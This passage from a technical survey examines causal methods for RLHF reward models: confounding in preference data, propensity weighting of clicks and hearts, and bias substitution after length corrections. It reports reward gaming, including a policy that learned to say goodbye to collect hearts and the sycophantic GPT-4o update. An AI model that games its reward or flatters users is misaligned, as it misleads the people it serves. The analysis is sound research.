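With no overlap, all three models barely beat chance, and the adversarial model did slightly worse than the others. The helpfulness output had never been trained on hacking requests, so it had to extrapolate. Hiding the aim also hid the prompt type, since the two were identical in training, and judging an answer may require information about whether the request is dangerous.

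The adversary helped most at ρ = 0.9, where there were a few mismatched cases to learn from. Making the two kinds of prompt look more alike to the model probably helped it apply what it learned about helpful poems to other requests. But the simplest model at ρ = 0.5 was more accurate than the adversarial model at ρ = 0.9, so in this experiment better overlap in the data improved accuracy more than the better architecture did.

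The test labels for mismatched cases are synthetic, so these figures measure agreement with whatever produced the labels, not with people. Training the adversary also requires a record of each user's aim, which a chat company usually lacks. Collecting new labels during online RLHF wouldn't supply the missing mismatched cases as long as people with each aim keep writing the same kinds of prompt.

### Adjusting a policy for the user's aim

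Le and colleagues try to build backdoor adjustment into DPO. Their method, Causal DPO, assumes that the data record every confounder. For HH-RLHF, they use the two modes as the confounder. For SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes, they use the subreddit, which is one of 18 communities with their own topics and tastes.

For each comparison, the algorithm inserts one possible value of the confounder into the prompt and computes the DPO loss, then repeats this for other values and averages the results. The problem is that it uses the same recorded preference every time. For example, a request to hack a phone appears once marked "harmlessness" and once marked "helpfulness", but both times the training label is the choice of a person who was judging harmlessness.

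In the niche-topic example, the policy would train on each verdict twice, once marked as an expert's and once as a layperson's. Under either marking, 75% of the verdicts favour the technical answer, so the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward predicts 75% for both groups. Averaging the two gives the same confounded 75%. A correct version would train on each verdict with its true marking, learn 80% for experts and 30% for laypeople, and then average them. Le and colleagues weight each value equally when there are few of them, which would give 55% here, compared with 40% using the groups' real shares.

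Even the correct version would need positivity, an assumption the paper doesn't state. Nobody judged hacking requests for helpfulness in HH-RLHF, so the data contain no such judgments to average. It also isn't clear that a designer would want this average, because half the reward for answering a hacking request would come from the preferences of people who want the instructions to work.

Le and colleagues nevertheless report improvements over ordinary DPO. For three small language models, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points on HH-RLHF and by 3.1 to 5.9 points on SHP. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 comparisons. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gains on HH-RLHF could easily be due to chance.

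The held-out comparisons also have the same confounding as the training data. Ordinary DPO aims to reproduce the observed choice rates, so removing the confounding should give no advantage on such a test and might lower accuracy. A better test would change how often each aim occurs with each type of prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did.

A language model judged the policies' responses against the preferred ones in the dataset, and Causal DPO had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the largest model on HH-RLHF, where Causal DPO won 57.5% of comparisons, against 58.2% for DPO and 59.9% for β-DPO, which adapts the KL coefficient during training. The judge was asked only which response was more helpful, even for prompts from harmlessness mode. In one of the paper's examples, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether a password cracker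 is easy to use. The Causal DPO policy says it is, and the judge chose this answer over the response in the dataset.

### Strain and other things nobody recorded

Researchers can't adjust for a confounder that isn't in the data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators' psychological strain might be one such confounder. They suggest that people who have spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

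In their model, if a fraction f of verdicts come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting response by δ, then the overall chance rises from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to about 0.12. At the KL coefficient of 0.05 that Shen and colleagues used, this gap multiplies the comforting response's odds under the optimal policy by about 11.

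Even if the raters are independent, hiring more of them wouldn't reduce the shift, because it doesn't average out. If raters at the same vendor are also affected together, the shift is harder to measure. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a workforce of 1,000 provides only as much information as 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on held-out verdicts from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift.

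All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses.

They call strain a confound, but whether it is strictly a confounder depends on how the work is assigned. If a vendor gives some raters long batches of distressing prompts, the batch determines both what they read and how strained they are, so strain distorts comparisons between types of prompt. If every rater gets a random mix, strain is unrelated to the prompt, and the choice rates correctly describe what this workforce prefers in its current condition. The designer may still not want a reward based on the preferences of exhausted people. Better working conditions might reduce that exhaustion, which randomising the prompts wouldn't do.

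Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not collected any data yet. They propose an audit with 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety cases. Auditors would sample at least five responses to each prompt and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much there is relative to practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting pattern should appear mostly in responses to the emotional prompts. But a company could produce the same pattern by deliberately training its model to console people, so finding it wouldn't show that raters were strained.

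Their planned pilot is even further removed from strain on human raters. It compares three versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose newly generated comparisons were rated by GPT-4o. The pilot can test whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether strain changes human verdicts. Testing that would require an experiment or rater-level records, including what each person had read beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would require ethical review. A company that already has distressing prompts to label could learn something about the effect more gently by randomising when each rater sees them.

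*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) recommends two ways to report what the data can't determine. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Partial identification gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose half of all users judge responses for harmlessness and the other half have a different aim. When a prompt asks for help with hacking, 90% of the first group prefer a refusal, but nobody in the second group has judged responses to such a prompt. The share of all users who would prefer the refusal could then be anywhere from 45% to 95%. That range doesn't settle which response the majority would prefer, and more verdicts from the first group wouldn't narrow it much.

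### Borrowing randomness from an instrument

An instrumental variable can help estimate a causal effect despite an unrecorded confounder, if a suitable one can be found. The instrument must change the cause of interest, share no causes with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through that cause (the exclusion condition).

Suppose a company wants to know whether worked examples make users more satisfied, but experts ask questions that attract more examples and are also easier to please. It flips a coin for each conversation and, on heads, instructs the assistant to include an example where possible. Examples then appear in 70% of answers instead of 30%, and satisfaction is 62% instead of 54%. The estimated effect of an example is:

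(0.62 − 0.54) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20

An example therefore raises satisfaction by 20 percentage points, at least in conversations where the instruction determined whether the answer included one. The coin flip is independent of users' expertise, so expertise can't explain the result. But if the instruction also makes answers longer, and users prefer longer answers, the exclusion condition fails and the 20 points include some of the effect of length.

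Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using a randomly assigned template as an instrument to estimate the effect of response quality on human preference without the influence of surface features. The template constrains a response's format independently of its content. The proposal includes no experiment, and the instrument seems badly suited. Raters react to format directly, which violates the exclusion condition, and if the template leaves quality unchanged, the denominator of the estimate is zero.

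An instrument that changed quality without changing length, format or tone would be valid, but instructions to a language model rarely change quality alone. A reward model also depends on many features, and separating their effects generally takes at least as many independent instruments as features. Frauen and colleagues cite an instrumental-variable method for alignment by Xia and colleagues. Its results would depend on the same kind of exclusion condition, which researchers can't fully verify from the data alone.

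### Assigning prompts at random

A company that can randomise templates can usually also randomise prompts, at least for paid annotators, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for doing so. Under random assignment, annotators' expertise and aims can't influence which prompts they judge, even if nobody recorded them. Random assignment also improves positivity, because laypeople will judge some specialist questions and experts will judge some simple ones.

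Researchers can collect preference data on a large scale using assigned prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people from five countries judged responses both to prompts they were given and to prompts they wrote. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. Prompts may be assigned non-randomly, so researchers using such data would still need to know how each person's prompts were chosen. The annotators also wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation, so their own interests still affect the later prompts.

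Randomising prompts is not enough if the responses are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that independently sampled responses tend to express similar values, even when they come from 21 different models. In one experiment, a language model judged responses to PRISM prompts according to particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. Policies fine-tuned on independently sampled responses won comparisons at close to the chance rate. When one model wrote four deliberately different responses at once, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The values were learnable, but the independently sampled responses had differed too little in the values they expressed.

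The main drawback of random assignment is that it is less realistic. A layperson may not be able to tell whether a specialist answer is correct, and people may care less about the answer to a question they didn't ask. This brings back the problem with consistency. If people judge answers to assigned questions differently from answers to their own, a randomised study accurately measures preferences that differ from those of real users. A company could reduce this risk by collecting both kinds of data and checking whether people with the same expertise give similar verdicts on assigned and self-written prompts of the same type.

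Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people to explain their choices and changing particular features of the responses. Annotators explained 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. An explanation can reveal that someone was judging safety rather than helpfulness, although people don't always know why they preferred an answer.

Recording users' aims is still useful under random assignment, because a reward model trained without them pools people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* showed that this pooling ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often each response beats a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 60% of users, but B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, so the pooled reward puts B first. If the aims were recorded, the designer could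 give each group the response it prefers, or at least decide openly how to weigh one group against the other.

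## Reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes

Assigning prompts at random requires paid annotators. A deployed chatbot collects reactions for free when users copy an answer, upvote it or add a heart. But users decide when to react, so the reactions are a self-selected sample of their opinions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict heart reactions to the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and they often came with a goodbye. Every message without a heart was a negative example in the training data, including correct answers that users read and found useful.

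Most written replies also don't indicate how good the answer was. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The final dataset of 186,000 examples leaves out messages that remained unclear instead of treating them as negative.

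Excluding responses that got no feedback doesn't make the remaining reactions representative. Users often complain about refusals, even correct ones, and presumably seldom thank the model for them. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 unjustified complaints of this kind. Without those corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal was 28.5% instead of 90.4%. So few examples probably had such a large effect because the data contained little other evidence about refusals.

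### Weighting each reaction by its rarity

The propensity score is the probability that a user reacts to a given prompt and response:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

Here X is the prompt and response together, and T is 1 if the user reacts. Let Y\* be 1 if the user is satisfied, whether or not anyone learns of it. Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded verdict by the probability of recording it:

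E[ T·Y\* / e(X) ] = E[ e(X)·P(Y\* = 1 | X) / e(X) ] = P(Y\* = 1)

The first step assumes that, for a given text, whether a user reacts is unrelated to how satisfied they are (unconfoundedness). The division requires every propensity to be above zero (positivity).

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 plain and 1,000 warm answers in programming conversations, and the same number of each in personal conversations. Users can vote answers up or down, and they vote mostly on plain programming answers and warm personal ones.

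| Invented data | Satisfied users | Votes | Upvotes | Upvotes ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, programming | 60% | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Plain, personal | 90% | 50 | 45 | 900 |
| Warm, programming | 50% | 50 | 25 | 500 |
| Warm, personal | 80% | 200 | 160 | 800 |

Warm answers get 185 upvotes out of 250 votes (74%) and plain ones get 165 out of 250 (66%), but plain answers satisfy more users in both kinds of conversation. Weighting correctly estimates that plain answers satisfy 1,500 out of 2,000 users (75%) and warm ones satisfy 1,300 out of 2,000 (65%).

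To train a reward model this way, engineers multiply each example's loss by 1/e(x). In the example above, the raw votes within each kind of conversation already favour plain answers, so a reward model that takes the conversation into account could learn the right preference without weights. Weights help when the model is too simple to fit every case and would otherwise fit mainly the texts that attract votes.

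### Two chances to be right

A doubly robust estimator also uses a model g(x) that predicts satisfaction, including for people who didn't vote. It then corrects the predictions using the recorded votes:

Estimate = average of [ g(x) + (T / e(x)) · (Y\* − g(x)) ]

Suppose g predicts 70% satisfaction for plain programming answers, but the true rate is 60%. The prediction implies 700 satisfied users and 140 upvotes among the 200 voters, but only 120 voted up. Dividing the shortfall of 20 by the propensity of 0.2 gives 100, and subtracting that from 700 gives the correct count of 600. If g had been right, the shortfall would have been zero and the propensity wouldn't have affected the estimate.

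The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. If m(x) is the true satisfaction rate and ê(x) the estimated propensity, the bias for a text is:

(e(x)/ê(x) − 1) · (m(x) − g(x))

This product is small when both are slightly wrong, but if the propensity is badly wrong, the correction can make the prediction worse. For example, if the propensity is estimated at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the correction changes the prediction from 70% to 30%, which is much further from the truth.

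### Copies, with no way to record a dislike

Unlike votes, which can be negative, a copy button records only approval, so an answer that nobody copied may be bad, or good but of a kind that people don't copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM for this problem. It assumes that a copy occurs exactly when the user is both satisfied and inclined to act. One network estimates the probability of satisfaction, p, and another estimates the propensity to act, e. Together they sort the examples into four latent groups. The last column below uses p = 0.6 and e = 0.5.

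| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to act | Copy | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 2/7 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 3/7 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 2/7 |

Training treats this uncopied answer as three-sevenths of a positive example and four-sevenths of a negative one. It then updates both networks, recalculates the shares and repeats.

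The paper proves that this loss is unbiased if the shares equal the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, because copies reveal only the product p × e. A copy rate of 30% is consistent with p = 0.6 and e = 0.5, but also with p = 0.5 and e = 0.6, or p = 0.3 and e = 1. Recalculating the shares during training also returns whichever of these pairs it started from (apart from a small smoothing term), so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. That would require something else, such as a change to the copy button that affects how often people copy but not how satisfied they are.

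The researchers tested ImplicitRM by simulating copies on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets with explicit ratings. From PKU-SafeRLHF, they used the ratings of how harmful a response is. They split each dataset's ratings at the median into good and bad, made the chance of a copy depend on that label, then hid copies at random to adjust the share of good answers with a recorded copy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

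| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The standard weighting methods did poorly because they also counted uncopied answers as negative. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method was greatest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher when 10% of good answers had a recorded copy, and 0.10 higher when 90% did.

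However, the simulation leaves out the problem that motivated the method. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that people copy good factual answers but rarely copy good conversation. In their simulated data, every good answer had the same chance of a recorded copy, whatever its topic. Treating answers without a recorded copy as negative then shrinks all the rewards by about the same factor, which lowers R² but shouldn't change which answer ranks higher.

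They also used reward models fitted to the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF feedback to train policies for 20 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. A language model judged whether the policies' responses to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench rose from 83.8% with the simplest reward model to 92.6% with ImplicitRM, and on WildGuardMix from 76.5% to 88.3%. The best alternatives reached 90.6% and 84.1%. These tests don't measure helpfulness, and a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score. The simulated users also copied safe answers, whereas Han and colleagues found that real users tend not to reward valid refusals.

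### Correcting for wrong clicks as well

Users tend to react to answers they feel strongly about, and some recorded feedback is mistaken. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an observational reward model that addresses the first problem with propensity weights and the second with a modified loss that accounts for how errors arise. This is a different method from the CausalRM that splits a representation in two.

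Correcting votes for noise requires knowing how often satisfied voters downvote and dissatisfied voters upvote, and these two error rates can't be estimated from the upvote share alone. Suppose 5% of satisfied voters downvote by accident and 10% of dissatisfied voters upvote by accident. If a share p of voters are satisfied, the expected upvote share is 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 0.85p. An observed upvote share of 61% therefore means that 60% of voters were satisfied.

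The evaluation used the same three datasets as ImplicitRM's. They contain ratings rather than clicks, so the method was again tested on constructed feedback, not a product's logs. The mean absolute error was 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Wang, Pan and colleagues report that RLHF produced gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. The policy's safety score on WildGuardMix was 0.865, so if the gain is relative to a baseline's score, that baseline scored about 0.58.

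### When chance decides who reads what

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, avoid estimating who chooses to react. Their method, causal preference optimisation, uses experiments that assign texts to readers at random and record a numerical response from each reader. The weights have a different job here, which is to estimate how readers would respond to the texts a policy writes:

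Value of policy f = average of [ (P_f(x) / P_R(x)) · Y ]

P_f(x) is the probability that the policy writes text x, P_R(x) is the probability that the experiment assigns it, and Y is the reader's response. Training raises this value without using a reward model. A doubly robust version adds a model of readers' responses. This model can be trained on non-random data because the known assignment probabilities correct its errors.

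The guarantee is weaker in practice. If an experiment draws from 1,000 texts, P_R is 1/1,000 for each of them and zero for every other text, but a language model mostly writes texts that aren't on the list. Lin and colleagues replaced the known probabilities with estimates from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts. This gives new texts a nonzero probability, but the probabilities are no longer known.

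One of their datasets recorded support for Hong Kong's democracy protesters, on a scale from 0 to 100, after people read texts assembled from randomly chosen arguments. The doubly robust estimate of the average response was 26.0 for causal preference optimisation, 25.2 for its doubly robust version, 24.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 22.3 for training on the response model alone. On a hate-speech dataset, the doubly robust version and training on the response model alone were almost tied (0.245 and 0.244).

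The researchers then reversed the sign of every response in the data used to fit the response model. Training on that model alone produced a significantly worse policy, while the doubly robust policy improved slightly, which they don't explain. The experiment is a severe test of robustness to a bad response model. They describe it as confounding, although it involves no confounder in the strict sense.

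### Where the weights fail

At a propensity of 0.001, about the rate of hearts on Meta's chatbot, each reaction gets a weight of 1,000, and so does each accidental click. Engineers can cap the weights, but a cap of 50 would give such a reaction only a twentieth of its proper weight. If nobody ever reacts to some kind of answer, reweighting can't recover what people thought of it.

A second failure is harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 people read the same answer, 600 are satisfied, and dissatisfied people are four times as likely to vote:

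| Invented data | Readers | Chance of voting | Votes | Votes ÷ 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 5% | 30 | 273 |
| Dissatisfied | 400 | 20% | 80 | 727 |

The propensity for this text is 110/1,000, or 0.11, for every reader. Weighting therefore scales up both kinds of vote equally, and the estimated satisfaction stays at 27% when the true figure is 60%. Weighting also fails to correct the estimate if an unrecorded trait, such as impatience, makes people both harder to please and quicker to vote. If people react to what they feel strongly about, weights based on the text can help when some texts provoke strong feelings in everyone, but not when readers of the same text differ in how strongly they feel.

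A company could ask a random sample of users to judge a response. It would then know each user's chance of being asked, but not their chance of answering.

Propensities also change when the policy does. A model trained to predict hearts learns roughly the product of satisfaction and propensity, so a policy can get more reward by writing messages of the kind people react to. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. They trained policies on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, the policy with the most weight on hearts received them on 0.128% of messages, 28% more than the baseline's rate of about 0.10%. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

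Accurate propensity weights would reduce the incentive to say goodbye. But engineers would have to estimate them from the old policy's conversations, where goodbyes mostly came at the end. Users may react differently to a chatbot that says goodbye after every message. Ordinary updates seem to cause fewer problems. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Engineers would still need to re-estimate the propensities from new reactions as the policy changes.

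### Users who like what the designer doesn't

Propensity weighting can correct for whose votes reach the data, but it doesn't restrict what the reward may depend on, as counterfactual invariance requires. Suppose every user votes on every answer, and the votes favour longer answers because users like length. All the propensities are 1, so weighting changes nothing and the reward still favours length. A designer who wants to correct selection bias and also make the reward counterfactually invariant has to combine the weights with another method, such as a penalty or ties.

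Users' preference for agreement raises the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. If the votes reflected what users in general enjoyed, correcting for who voted would not have fixed the problem.

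Real feedback doesn't always favour surface features. Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight conventional reward models. That part tests whether a reward model can choose the factually correct answer despite misleading style and length. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain when an answer is long and wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues checked that predicted hearts had little correlation with length. Their policies' responses stayed within 2% of the baseline's length, but became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

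## Training a policy against a corrected reward model

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users would react with a heart. Its predictions tracked users' reactions well across ordinary updates to the chatbot, but the policies trained on it learned to say goodbye. A corrected reward model could fail in the same way, because training a policy on it makes any behaviour it still rewards more common.

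Suppose a correction removes all dependence on length but leaves a bonus of 0.2 for a confident tone. The reward model then predicts that a confident answer beats an otherwise equal one 55% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting that difference would take about 400 comparisons, so an ordinary audit could easily miss the bonus. But with β at 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the confident answer's odds by exp(0.2 / 0.02) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so if the reference policy hedged half its answers, the optimal policy would almost never hedge.

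Some methods can't come near this optimum. Best-of-N selection, for example, can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so a reward model that works well for choosing among 64 answers may still fail under PPO.

### Five ways a correction can turn out

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when engineers remove one spurious feature from a reward and train a policy on the result. They compare the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards at the same β. They classify the outcome by whether the true reward rises or falls, and by whether the average level of any other spurious feature changes.

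| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The standard correction for length regresses the reward on a list of features, using responses from the audit distribution, and then subtracts the length term. If engineers repeat the regression with the corrected reward on the same responses, the length coefficient is exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so the correction passes this check by construction. The check doesn't cover the policy-induced distribution, which contains the responses the policy generates after training.

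The choice of audit responses can also change the correction. In one simulation, the reward contained a squared length term, so it fell with length among short responses and rose with length among average ones. A correction estimated on responses of average length removed a bonus for length. A correction estimated on much shorter responses had a negative slope, so subtracting it increased that bonus. Length correlated with quality in the reference policy, so the first correction lowered average quality by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

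### Why audit scores can't tell the outcomes apart

The first theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that no score calculated from the audit distribution, such as accuracy, a win rate or a correlation, can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the features, the reward before and after correction, and the true reward of each audited response.

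The proof is an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward is the sum of all three features, and the correction removes length. Under each of four reference policies, every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The policies differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality. The table shows the optimal policy's average confidence and quality before and after the correction, with β = 1.

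| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses and both rewards are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too.

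After the correction, all four policies have the same average confidence and quality. The outcomes differ only because the length bonus had different side effects. In the last row, longer answers tended to be better, so rewarding length had accidentally raised quality. A designer who only wants to know how good the corrected policy is has no reason to treat the four cases differently.

Confidence also falls in the two middle rows. The paper's definition of substitution includes any change in another spurious feature, even an improvement. The word "substitution" suggests that confidence should rise, which happens only if longer answers tend to be less confident. Changing the correlation in the middle rows from 0.5 to −0.5 raises confidence from 0.5 to 1, and the proof still works.

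The corrected reward in this example is the sum of confidence and quality, so it is counterfactually invariant to length: changing length alone leaves it the same. Even a perfect causal correction can therefore lead to any of the four outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the policy gives a single response to each prompt and is exactly optimal for its reward at a fixed β. It also assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses, a condition met in the proof by cutting off the extreme tails of the normal distributions. Finally, it assumes that no feature is redundant given the others and that each can vary while the others stay fixed.

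The theorem shows that audits can fail, but they may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO.

If the audited responses come from the reference policy and the auditor knows β, however, the auditor can estimate the optimal policy's averages without any training by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This works poorly when the optimal policy mostly writes responses that the reference policy rarely writes. In the confident-tone example, suppose the reference policy writes only one confident answer in 22,000. About half of the optimal policy's answers would be confident, but an audit of 5,000 responses would probably contain no confident answers.

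Accuracy is also a weak measure because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. In the confident-tone example, it would reduce the multiplier from 22,000 to about 150. A correction that shrinks all the rewards could therefore seem to reduce bias when it has only weakened training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the rewards before and after a correction.

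### The evidence that would be enough

The second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that a tester can determine the outcome of a correction from the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes.

Like the first theorem, this one requires bounded rewards and features that can vary separately. It also requires a correct list of the spurious features and access to the true reward. With a finite sample, the tester has to replace exact equality with margins of error.

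The true reward is the hardest of these to obtain. A tester has to use a substitute, such as factual accuracy or a judge's verdict, and a judge may share the reward model's weaknesses. As with RATE, averages can hide changes that cancel out. The test also covers only the listed features, so it can show at most that no substitution occurred among them.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's responses, and repeating the test with a second reference policy from a different model family. A short PPO run or best-of-N selection would be enough, although best-of-N is the weaker test.

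### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution occurs in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and did four training runs with each penalty. They then gave the trained policies open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right.

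| Measure | Before this training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Calibration error measures the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the difference. Accuracy with the larger penalty varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty.

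The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, in which the policy became more confident as it became less accurate. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the loss of accuracy accounts for almost four-fifths of the 0.19 increase in the gap between them.

Their explanation is that hedges take up words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a policy can gain in two ways by dropping them. This could account for the rise in confidence but doesn't explain why the policy got more questions wrong. They didn't check whether the reward depended more on confidence among the trained policy's responses. They also didn't count refusals, which the grader would have marked as wrong, though they think an increase in refusals is unlikely.

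Sycophancy, measured as how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it, didn't change significantly. The team had reason to expect a change because they had found a link between sycophancy and length. They had studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had, in other users' opinion, behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Favouring short responses could therefore favour endorsement. However, the data are observational, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the writer had no reliable association with length.

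### Does the result apply to an invariant reward?

A length penalty makes a reward invariant only if it exactly cancels the excess reward the model gives for length. An exact match seems unlikely in this experiment. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens may have limited the increase. With the larger penalty, responses ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. The penalized reward probably gave the policy an incentive to remove padding, which an invariant reward would not do.

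The size of the penalty suggests the same thing. It subtracted 0.08 from the reward for every token, and β was 0.02. If the reward model had been neutral about length, the optimal policy would multiply an answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55, for each token removed. The actual policies were far from that optimum, so the experiment also doesn't meet the theorems' assumption of exact optimisation. It mainly shows what can happen when a reward favours short answers, and the loss of accuracy may not occur with an invariant reward.

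The broader concern applies here too, because a length-invariant reward can still favour a confident tone. Whether removing the length bonus makes the policy's tone more confident depends on how engineers control training.

If β is fixed and the length bonus adds to the rest of the reward, the correction doesn't change the odds of a confident answer relative to a hedged one of the same length. Average confidence changes only because the mix of lengths changes, as the middle rows of the theorem's example show.

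If they instead stop training at a fixed KL divergence, removing the reward for one trait lets the policy move further towards the others. Suppose length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, normally distributed and equally rewarded. Without the length bonus, the policy can move 22% further towards both confidence and quality at the same KL divergence. By the paper's definitions this is a contaminated success, because the answers become both better and more confident.

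### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published methods for removing length bias. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of reward against length across all responses and subtract it from the reward. Fein and colleagues compare the reward model's internal representations of long and short responses to the same prompt, then remove the direction that separates them.

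For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt. It also shows the length-controlled win rate of each corrected model's selections against the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no difference.

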